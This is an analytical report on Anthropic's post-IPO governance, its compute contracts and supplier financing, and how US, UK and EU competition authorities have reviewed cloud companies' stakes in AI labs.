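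Google and Amazon receive the same public accounts as every other shareholder, and Delaware law lets shareholders request certain company records if they have a proper purpose. The two companies probably learn more through their contracts. Google has to know Anthropic's revenue to check whether Anthropic has met a target, and before the listing Google could learn figures that the public did not have.

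Delaware also lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue if they believe its directors failed to balance profit with their other duties. Google and Amazon easily qualify, though courts give directors a lot of freedom in striking that balance.

The conditions on future funding give Google more influence than any of these rights, but the public does not know how much. Rijo found that Anthropic had redacted the revenue targets in its contract with Google and the capacity units in its contract with Amazon. If Anthropic expects to exceed the targets easily, the conditions hardly matter. Zinner also cautions that such rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

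### Whether safety decisions are protected

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that is unusually good at hacking. The co-founders want to release it, but the directors elected by the trust want six more weeks of testing. If all four of the trust's seats are filled, the board can delay the release by four votes to three. Google, Amazon and the public cannot remove those four directors for costing them money. The co-founders cannot remove them through the general vote either, but might eventually do so with the employees' help.

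This protection works only if the trust's directors are more cautious than the founders. If the founders wanted the delay and the other four directors didn't, the same majority could approve the release and even dismiss Amodei as chief executive. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The backgrounds of the three directors the trust had elected by October 2026 support his view. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell was the finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and Vas Narasimhan runs the drugmaker Novartis. They know how to oversee large companies, but none of them is an AI safety researcher.

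The trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They could make up for the directors' lack of technical knowledge by questioning them closely and replacing them if necessary. But electing directors is an indirect way to influence a single release. Bilanz reports that the trust can stop company decisions, and the directors it elects can certainly do so when they vote together. OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power because it can halt a release without persuading the company's board.

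OpenAI's agreement with California also requires its directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests in every decision, including those about safety, though they may still choose the cautious option.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but also concentrates authority in a small group. This is a fair assessment, though the structure protects better against investors than against founders. Google could double its Class N shares and still have no vote on a release. Protection from founders depends on a full set of trust directors, their willingness to disagree and the employees' support.

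Financial pressure can also come from inside the company. The Class F and Class E shares earn nothing, but the co-founders and many employees also own ordinary shares. They would lose money if a safety problem delayed an important product, just as Google would. The trustees are the only group in the structure that Anthropic describes as financially disinterested.

The revenue targets can also give Anthropic a financial reason to release a model early, even if Google doesn't ask it to. Suppose Anthropic is $500 million short of a target that would unlock $5 billion from Google, and a new model would bring in $1 billion in its first month. Delaying the model by a month for more testing could then cost Anthropic the $5 billion as well as the sales.

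The listing made this pressure easier to resist. Only $10 billion of Google's conditional money remains, and by Mowshowitz's count Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before it went public, so it could afford to miss a target and lose the payment. But its commitments to buy computing power are many times larger, and it owes much of that money whether or not it releases a model on time.

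## Computing contracts and supplier finance as a source of influence

Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion on computing power and related infrastructure over the next two decades. Several of the suppliers, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, also own shares in Anthropic. Those shares normally carry no vote, but a supplier can still limit a lab's choices through its prices, its schedule for adding capacity and its terms for ending a contract. A lab that has committed most of its budget to one supplier also has less to spend with others.

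### How the money circulates

An investor that also sells computing power can earn money from a lab in two ways, usually in this order:

1. The supplier buys shares in the lab.
2. The lab signs a computing commitment, a contract to buy cloud or chip capacity that it often has to pay for even if it doesn't use it.
3. The supplier delivers the capacity and records the lab's payments as revenue.
4. The lab builds better models and wins customers, so investors value it more highly.
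5. The supplier records a gain on its shares.

Critics call a supplier's funding of its own customers circular financing, because part of the supplier's revenue began as its own money. Amazon's latest agreement with Anthropic is close to a pure example. Amazon will provide the remaining funding, up to $15 billion, in installments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches its capacity milestones, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

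Amazon's gains on its stake in Anthropic have been larger than its sales to the company. It recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). At the end of September, Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum Anthropic must spend with it by 2036 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding it Up*).

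The money can also pass through a third company. In November 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud (Allmind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Azure runs largely on Nvidia chips, so Nvidia may get some of its investment back through Microsoft's chip orders.

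A year later, seven companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its stock-market listing. Anthropic named them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which sell computing capacity, chips or memory. Their purchase equals about 37% of the computing and infrastructure bills due in the year from October 2026. They paid $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), which made their shares worth $34.9 billion. By the close the next day, their value had fallen to $27.9 billion.

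How worrying this is depends on where the rest of the money comes from. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so investors were paying for much of it. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17.0 billion and those costs were $9.9 billion. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in October, which suggests that it had used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money.

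Google and Amazon had together invested about $51 billion by November, equal to 22% of what Anthropic must spend with them. Most of the money for that spending therefore has to come from other investors and customers. A few of those customers are also suppliers, which use Claude in their own products, but the argument that the revenue is circular was much stronger in 2025 than it is now.

The greater danger is that a supplier's sales and investment gains depend on the same company. If Anthropic's growth stopped, Amazon would lose future orders and the value of its stake at the same time. In May 2026, The Decoder cited a report that Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for about half of the $2 trillion in signed but undelivered orders at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

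### What Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic reported total commitments of $895.4 billion in its filing of 2 November 2026 and $900.9 billion in the version filed eight days later. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

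Anthropic may not have to pay all of this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier total is subject to conditions or termination rights. That leaves about $682 billion, or 76%, that Anthropic would find hard to avoid.

The minimums for the three cloud companies below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Broadcom figure comes from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report from September.

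| Supplier | Amount | Period | Payable if unused | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Yes, once delivered | After such a breach, or for parts Microsoft has not delivered |
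| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Main lease runs five years | Largely | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | During the initial period and notice period | 90 days' notice, once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic also plans to buy more capacity on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion but leaves that amount out of its table of commitments because the cost depends on how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic deploys it.

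The minimums have been rising. Google's was $114.5 billion in the filing of 26 October and $121.3 billion a week later. Press reports in May had given a figure of $200 billion over five years, which Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) put at more than 40% of Google's cloud backlog. Zinner cautions that the press and filing figures may cover different agreements, so the filing doesn't necessarily correct the press reports.

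If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. This makes changing supplier expensive. Suppose that by 2033 Anthropic has bought $100 billion of capacity from Google and needs another $21.3 billion, just enough to reach the minimum. A rival offers the same capacity for $15 billion. If Anthropic accepts, it pays the rival $15 billion and still owes Google $21.3 billion, so the rival would have to charge nothing to match Google. Once Anthropic has reached the minimum, Google has to compete for every further order.

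So far Anthropic has had too little computing power. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. If it orders too little, it may lose customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times in ten.

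Anthropic can easily pay the first year's bills. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale. The total is about 3.5 times the $70.7 billion due in the first year and 55% of the amount it expects to incur by the end of 2030. Paying later bills will depend on continued growth, as the $70.7 billion is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

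These fixed bills also make it more costly to delay a model. If Anthropic spent six extra weeks testing one, about $8 billion of its commitments would fall due during those weeks. Its older models would still earn money, and it has enough cash to wait, but a lab with smaller reserves might not be able to.

### Broadcom's notes in place of rent

Broadcom works with Google on TPUs and leases equipment built around them to Anthropic. It has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward the lease. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that the loan could cover about a third of a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion.

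When a subsidiary owes Broadcom its quarterly rent, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note convertible into Anthropic shares instead of cash. The agreement says that "in no event" will Anthropic draw cash on a note, as Rijo found in the exhibits to the October filing.

The notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter rather than paying it in cash. Over five years, $1 billion of debt grows to about $1.56 billion at 9% (2.25% a quarter), or about $1.90 billion at 13% (3.25% a quarter).

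| Time since Anthropic issued a $1 billion note | Debt at 9% | Debt at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
| 3 years | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 5 years | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

Anthropic would issue the notes over time, because each one replaces a rent payment. If it used the $42 billion evenly over 20 quarters and repaid nothing early, it would owe about $52 billion after five years at 9% interest, or about $58 billion at 13%. Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its listing. If it can choose to pay the rent in cash, it probably should, since it now has plenty of cash and is unlikely to earn 9% on it.

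Certain defaults could make a large part of the lease payments due immediately while also limiting Anthropic's ability to use the notes to pay them. Anthropic has also placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

A lender in this position can overlook a breach in return for something else. For example, Broadcom might ask Anthropic to order more chips or accept a higher price. That is only a possibility, but Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that Broadcom's two roles create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect its access to computing power.

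Amazon has a different advantage as a lender. When its older loans to Anthropic mature, it can recover them by deducting the amount from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. It has no reason to do this while the loans would be worth far more if converted into shares. But if Anthropic's share price collapsed, Amazon could withhold payments that Anthropic was counting on, rather than wait with other creditors to be repaid.

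### Selling Claude through the clouds

Anthropic depends on the same cloud companies to sell its models. Customers can buy Claude through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill them, deduct a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic.

These marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes. In the first nine months of 2026 they brought in about 44%, or roughly $14.6 billion of $33.2 billion, down from 48% a year earlier.

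If the marketplaces had raised their fees by five percentage points, Anthropic would have kept about $730 million less over nine months, a sum larger than its operating loss in the third quarter. A cloud company could also promote its own models more heavily, or use sales figures to see which industries are adopting Claude.

Anthropic contracts directly with customers who buy through the marketplace, so it knows who they are and could try to sell to them outside it. But a large company may already keep its data in Amazon's cloud and have a budget it must spend there. Such a customer might find it easier to switch to a different model than to move to another cloud just to use Claude.

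### OpenAI's deals with its suppliers

OpenAI has combined investment and computing contracts in several ways. The table gives the terms the companies have announced, because OpenAI has not published its contracts.

| Supplier | What the supplier provides | What OpenAI buys |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | An existing stake of about 27% | A further $250 billion of Azure services (October 2025) |
| Amazon | A planned $50 billion investment, of which $35 billion is conditional (February 2026) | $100 billion of cloud capacity on top of an earlier $38 billion contract |
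| Nvidia | A $30 billion investment (February 2026) | Large amounts of capacity on Nvidia chips |
| AMD | A warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares (October 2025) | Chips that need six gigawatts of power |

Microsoft is still the most important of these suppliers. OpenAI expected to spend around $45 billion on servers in 2026, most of it with Microsoft, according to a May article in The Decoder. Under the April 2026 agreement, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud, but that does not cancel its existing purchase commitments.

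If Amazon invests the full $50 billion, its investment will equal about 36% of the $138 billion that OpenAI has promised to spend with Amazon. This is considerably more circular than Anthropic's arrangements with Google and Amazon. OpenAI also expected a large loss for 2026, so it relies more on investors to pay its computing bills.

Nvidia's deal with OpenAI shows why announced figures need some caution. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Five months later, Nvidia committed $30 billion as part of OpenAI's general funding round.

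AMD's deal works in the opposite direction, because the supplier gives shares to its customer. OpenAI can buy AMD shares for one cent each, but only in portions that become available as it takes more chips and AMD's share price rises. The last portion requires a share price of $600. At that price, OpenAI could pay $1.6 million for shares worth $96 billion. AMD would in effect have given OpenAI a discount at the expense of AMD's shareholders.

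Google's purchase minimum penalises Anthropic for buying too little, while AMD's warrant rewards OpenAI for buying more. Both terms can distort the labs' choice of chips. If OpenAI were one order away from receiving another portion of AMD's shares, it might choose AMD even if Nvidia's chips suited its models better.

Outsiders should learn more about these contracts when OpenAI publishes a prospectus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its listing in 2027.

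### Where suppliers could use their influence

A supplier probably has the most influence during a shortage. Anthropic told investors that the spread of advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to KSL. Google also needs TPUs for its own Gemini models, so each chip it rents to Anthropic is one it can't use itself. A contract may set delivery dates, but if Google missed one, a lawsuit could take years and would not increase the supply of chips.

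Microsoft told investors in late October that some capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule, Sean reports. Anthropic can cancel the undelivered parts of its Microsoft contract, but it would then have to find the capacity elsewhere. The delay doesn't show that Microsoft put its own products first.

The evidence for an effect on prices is better. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on computing power under short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year ones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company named this as a main cause of its operating loss, along with $2.0 billion of charges for its donation programme. A 13% premium on the short-term capacity would have been enough to account for the entire $567 million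 loss.

Still, high prices in a shortage are different from a supplier using its position to get something else. Anthropic has not said that anyone charged it more than other customers or asked it to change its models. The shortage clearly made long contracts more attractive, even though they reduce Anthropic's freedom later.

SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that develops Claude's competitor Grok, could harm Anthropic more suddenly. Anthropic expects SpaceXAI to deliver all the capacity in December 2026. After that, Anthropic will spend about $3.1 billion a month with SpaceXAI, or $37 billion a year. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending on all computing and infrastructure.

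Anthropic and SpaceXAI can each end their computing contract with 90 days' notice. This protects Anthropic from paying for capacity it doesn't want, but if Musk wanted the chips for Grok or wanted to hurt a rival, Anthropic could have three months to replace them. The contract may therefore be less reliable than the Broadcom leases, which neither side can cancel unless the other defaults.

Orders can also reveal a lab's plans. An order for a very large block of chips for March suggests that the lab intends to train a new model that spring, and knowing this might help Google and Amazon schedule their own releases. Anthropic has warned investors about this risk, but the warning is not evidence that either company has misused the information.

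The closest thing to a documented case of a supplier using its contractual power is Microsoft's hint, before the April 2026 amendment, that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon. Microsoft's bargaining power came from its exclusive rights under its contract with OpenAI, not from its shares.

Outsiders would find it hard to detect quieter pressure. Anthropic removed the price of each group of chips from the contracts it published. Cape Fear Advisors point out that its prospectus defines major holders and related parties by their voting shares, so its largest relationships fall outside the sections meant to reveal conflicts of interest. They also found a commitment of about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai that appears in Akamai's filings but not in Anthropic's prospectus.

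### What limits the suppliers' influence

Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one supplier by learning to run its models on four kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. Rijo reports that it manages them as "a single, fungible pool", so it can move some work from one supplier to another. AMD has promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply computing capacity expected to exceed $20 billion, which gives Anthropic another option if Google or Amazon asks for too much.

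Having several suppliers helps less in a general shortage, when none of them has spare capacity. The alternatives also overlap, because Google designs the TPUs behind the Broadcom leases and TSMC manufactures all four kinds of chip. A problem at TSMC could affect every supplier at once.

Suppliers also depend on the labs, but to very different degrees. Cape Fear Advisors compared the average yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's total revenue.

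| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale (data centres) | About 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

SpaceX would lose a huge customer if it ended its contracts with Anthropic, so it seems unlikely to cancel them as a hostile act unless it could quickly rent the chips to others or use them profitably itself. Broadcom would also hurt its own business by pushing Anthropic into default. The argument from mutual dependence is much weaker for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could lose Anthropic's payments without serious damage to their total revenue. They also run the marketplaces and sell competing models.

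Their shares give them a different reason for restraint. A 10% fall in the value of Amazon's Anthropic stake would cost it about $24 billion, more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments, so Amazon would be foolish to cause a crisis at Anthropic to get a slightly higher price. But the stake does little to discourage smaller steps that don't slow Anthropic's growth, such as a modest increase in fees.

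Supplier loans are probably the least important source of influence currently. Anthropic has ample cash and says it has historically exceeded Google's revenue targets. Its dependence on suppliers for physical capacity is harder to avoid. Anthropic is moving towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly, which should reduce its dependence on the three cloud companies but will make it more dependent on Broadcom.

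## How competition law treats minority stakes in AI labs

Competition authorities in the US, the UK and the EU have all examined stakes that Microsoft, Google or Amazon hold in OpenAI and Anthropic. As of early December 2026, no authority is publicly known to have blocked or undone any of these investments. Merger law mainly concerns votes and control, but much of the three investors' influence comes from their contracts with the labs.

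### When an investor must notify the US authorities

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of certain large purchases before completing them. In 2026 an investor generally has to notify them if a purchase would leave it holding more than about $134 million of another company's voting shares.

A share counts as voting only if its holder can currently vote for directors. Google paid $10 billion for Class N shares in Anthropic in November 2026, about 75 times the notification threshold. But holders of those shares can't vote for directors, so Google probably didn't have to notify anyone. The same applies when Amazon converts its notes into Class N shares.

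OpenAI was a partnership and later a limited liability company when Microsoft made its main investments. An investor in that kind of company must notify only if it becomes entitled to at least half of the profits, or half of the assets if the company closes. Microsoft's $10 billion investment of January 2023 may therefore not have required notification either. The act also exempts purchases by federal agencies, such as the Commerce Department's purchase of Intel shares.

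The authorities can challenge a deal even if nobody had to report it. Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans any purchase of shares that may substantially lessen competition. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors and sold it paint and fabrics. Du Pont had bought the shares almost 40 years earlier. Google and Amazon are also large suppliers of Anthropic, which they partly own, but their shares don't carry votes, as du Pont's did.

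### The exemption for passive investors

An investor does not have to notify the authorities if it ends up with 10% or less of a company's voting shares and buys them solely as an investment, with no intention of taking part in the company's basic business decisions. A state fund that bought 2% of Anthropic's voting shares could probably use this exemption, even though the shares would cost billions of dollars.

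An investor that wants a board seat cannot use the exemption for passive investors. The authorities also treat competing with the company as a sign that an investor isn't passive, so Google would struggle to claim the exemption for even a small voting stake in Anthropic. Google doesn't need the exemption to buy non-voting shares.

### The ban on shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bans a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, unless the companies or their competing sales are small. The FTC staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that one person had sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for over three years. That person was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023.

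The study did not say the overlap was illegal. Proving a violation would have been difficult because Hoffman sat on the board of a nonprofit and the two companies sold few competing products before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

The text of the ban covers directors and officers but does not mention observers, so Microsoft's former observer seat at OpenAI was legally safer than a directorship would have been.

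### The UK's three levels of control

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company any of three levels of control over another:

- Material influence is the ability to influence the company's policy, including its strategy and commercial goals. An investor with more than 25% of the votes can usually block important resolutions, but a board seat, a supply contract or a loan may also be enough.
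- De facto control is the ability to determine the company's policy without a majority of the votes.
- Legal control is a controlling interest, normally more than half of the votes.

A move to a higher level counts as a new merger, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains. An investor that gains influence without reaching the next level does not trigger a review.

The deal must also pass a size test. In 2024 the target needed UK sales of more than £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal is completed and its main terms are known.

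| Partnership | Decision | Level of control | UK size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no later rise to de facto control | Not decided |
| Google–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | Sales too low; share of supply not decided |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Not decided | Sales and share of supply both too low |

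### Microsoft and OpenAI: no change of control

The Microsoft case failed because the CMA found no recent increase in Microsoft's control. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019, which Microsoft acknowledged. But it was too late to review that investment, which the CMA had not examined at the time because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a note about its new agreement with OpenAI, and the CMA again decided not to investigate because Microsoft's level of control had probably not changed.

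The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, after the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal. It had to decide whether Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI's policy to determining it.

There was considerable evidence that Microsoft influenced OpenAI. Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to affect OpenAI's commercial policy, and it controlled most of the computing power OpenAI needed. In 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The 2019 and 2021 agreements also gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director of the nonprofit, but Microsoft never used it, and the 2023 agreement left it out.

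OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft did not have even material influence over it. In September 2024 it changed its account and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its hold over inputs critical to OpenAI. OpenAI had a reason to play down Microsoft's power when the investigation began, and later had a reason to complain about Microsoft because the companies were discussing OpenAI's restructuring around that time.

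But OpenAI chose which models to develop, made a deal with Apple and raised billions of dollars from other investors. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return.

Changes made during the investigation also helped Microsoft, and the CMA might have reached a different decision a few months earlier. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power. Six weeks later the CMA cited OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft as an important reason for finding that Microsoft had only "a high level of material influence".

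Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a British campaign group, said the outcome was a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The government had been pressing regulators to support economic growth. Critics also noted that the CMA decided the case a day after formally opening it. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) confirms the timing, but this is weak evidence of a rushed decision because the CMA had already been collecting evidence for more than a year.

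### Google and Anthropic: no material influence

Google did not have even the lowest level of control over Anthropic. *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024) notes that Google had non-voting shares and no right to a board seat. As far as Anthropic knew, none of the trustees who elect some of its directors had ever worked for Google.

A side letter first signed in October 2022 gave Google the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such a right can give an investor influence. But other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic's internal documents gave no sign that it deferred to Google, and most contacts between the two companies concerned technical matters.

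The CMA also considered whether Anthropic depended on Google as a supplier. Anthropic bought computing power from Amazon as well, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. Weil, another law firm, sees the non-exclusive contracts as central to the decision.

This part of the analysis is now out of date. Anthropic has since made very large spending commitments to Google, so a new review would need to reassess how easily Anthropic could do without Google's chips. But Amazon is still a large alternative supplier, and Google still has no voting rights in Anthropic.

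### Amazon and Anthropic: too small in the UK

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because the deal failed both size tests. Anthropic's UK sales did not exceed £70 million. The CMA measured the companies' combined share of supply in several ways, using data from them and from others, and none gave a share as high as 25%.

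CCIA (2024), a trade association for large technology companies, argued that Amazon and Anthropic overlapped only in developing AI models, where the CMA had counted over 300 competitors. It also saw no sign that Anthropic would have entered cloud computing if Amazon had not invested.

Amazon had no votes in Anthropic, but it could consult and advise the company's managers, as Google could. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* adds that Amazon had a right to be told first about any potential change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. Such a right can discourage other buyers, who may not want to spend months preparing an offer that Amazon could then beat.

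The deal would probably not be too small for UK merger review today. The UK raised the sales threshold to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic would exceed the threshold if about 0.4% of that revenue came from UK customers. A new test also covers large companies that buy stakes in smaller firms they do not compete with. It applies if one company has UK sales above £350 million and supplies at least a third of some product in the UK, and the other has a link to the UK.

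The CMA would still need a recent deal that raised the investor's level of control. It probably has until March 2027 to review Google's November 2026 share purchase, but only if that purchase gave Google material influence for the first time. Buying more non-voting shares makes that hard to show.

### Why "no merger" does not mean "no harm"

The CMA first asks whether a merger has occurred, then whether it harms competition. In all three cases it stopped at the first question. In its Microsoft decision, the CMA wrote that the lack of jurisdiction "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". Joel Bamford, the official who signed the decision, also warned against reading it as a clean bill of health, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

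The CMA had worried that Microsoft might restrict other companies' access to OpenAI's models to win customers for its own cloud and office software. It did not decide whether that was likely. If a hospital chose Azure over a cheaper cloud because only Azure offered the OpenAI model it needed, the cheaper provider would lose a customer as a result of the partnership, whether or not Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

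In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA treated this as a merger, examined its effect on competition and cleared it. The CMA's review of Microsoft's much larger investment in OpenAI ended before it reached the question of competition.

The UK can still use its laws against anti-competitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position, which don't require a merger. These cases usually take longer than merger reviews, and the authority has to prove harmful conduct rather than assess whether a deal is likely to cause harm.

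### What the FTC found in the companies' documents

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. It used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies sent material until September 2024, including:

- their agreements and the documents explaining why they had made them
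- records of decisions about product releases, oversight rights and regular meetings
- their own analyses of competition and market shares
- information they had given to other governments

FTC staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had received much more than shares. The staff withheld many details and often did not name the company involved.

| Right or benefit | What the documents showed in at least one partnership |
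|---|---|
| Consultation | The cloud company's executives could advise the lab and received advance notice of important decisions |
| Equal treatment | The lab could not release a new model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud |
| Business information | The cloud company saw customer numbers and weekly revenue trends |
| Technical knowledge | Engineers worked inside the partner company, which one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on knowledge |
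| Model outputs | The cloud company planned to train its own models on the lab's outputs |

One cloud company described its partnership as a bridge until its own models became competitive. Another document called a partnership a "crystal ball" for future AI infrastructure needs. The labs, in turn, received discounted computing power, technical support and access to the cloud companies' customers.

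The staff identified three main risks. Other AI developers might find it harder to obtain chips and skilled staff, the labs might find it harder to change supplier, and the cloud companies might use confidential information to build competing products. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. OpenAI's early experience suggests that changing supplier can be slow. It agreed in July 2019 to move its systems to Azure and was apparently still moving them 17 months later.

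The study is strong evidence of what the contracts allowed but much weaker evidence of harm. The staff gathered documents only from the five partners, not from rivals or customers, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Some terms have since changed. Microsoft, for example, lost its exclusive licence in April 2026.

Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the FTC staff's study but told readers to skip the section on risks or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". His criticism is fair where the staff discuss market-wide effects, which they had not studied. It is less fair on confidential information, because the documents showed that the cloud companies received it and that at least one planned to use a lab's outputs for its own models. Ferguson also wanted the FTC to stop large technology companies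 from controlling AI developers as a way to weaken a competitive threat.

### What enforcement followed

Ferguson became FTC chair three days after the study appeared. In August 2025 the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the study's significance uncertain under the new administration (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025). The FTC has reportedly been investigating Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses since late 2024, but it is not publicly known to have brought a case against any of the three partnerships.

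The European Commission announced in January 2024 that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. That June its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said it could not, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. EU merger law covers a minority stake only if it gives the investor "decisive influence", a higher standard than the UK's "material influence". The Commission can still challenge exclusive contracts or abuse of a dominant position, but no such case against these partnerships is publicly known.

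### Anthropic and the Google search case

The most serious threat to one of these stakes, Google's in Anthropic, came from a case about internet search. In August 2024 a federal court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. The Justice Department and a group of states then asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including the Anthropic stake, and to bar it from making new ones.

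In March 2025, the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments and asked instead for advance notice of future AI deals, according to Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025). Google had argued that keeping the investments was important for national security. The department feared that a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. A sale would also have put about 14% of Anthropic on the market while the company still depended heavily on private funding.

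In a May 2025 brief, the Department of Justice (2025) continued to ask that Google be required to give notice of its AI investments, arguing that Google's position in search gave it an advantage in generative AI. This requirement could have filled a gap, because the ordinary rules let Google buy billions of dollars of non-voting shares without notifying the authorities.

Judge Amit Mehta refused in September 2025 to order the sale of Google's Chrome browser and rejected a possible later sale of Android, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) reports. He entered the final order on 5 December 2025. It runs for six years, according to Badini, a lawyer at Winston & Strawn.

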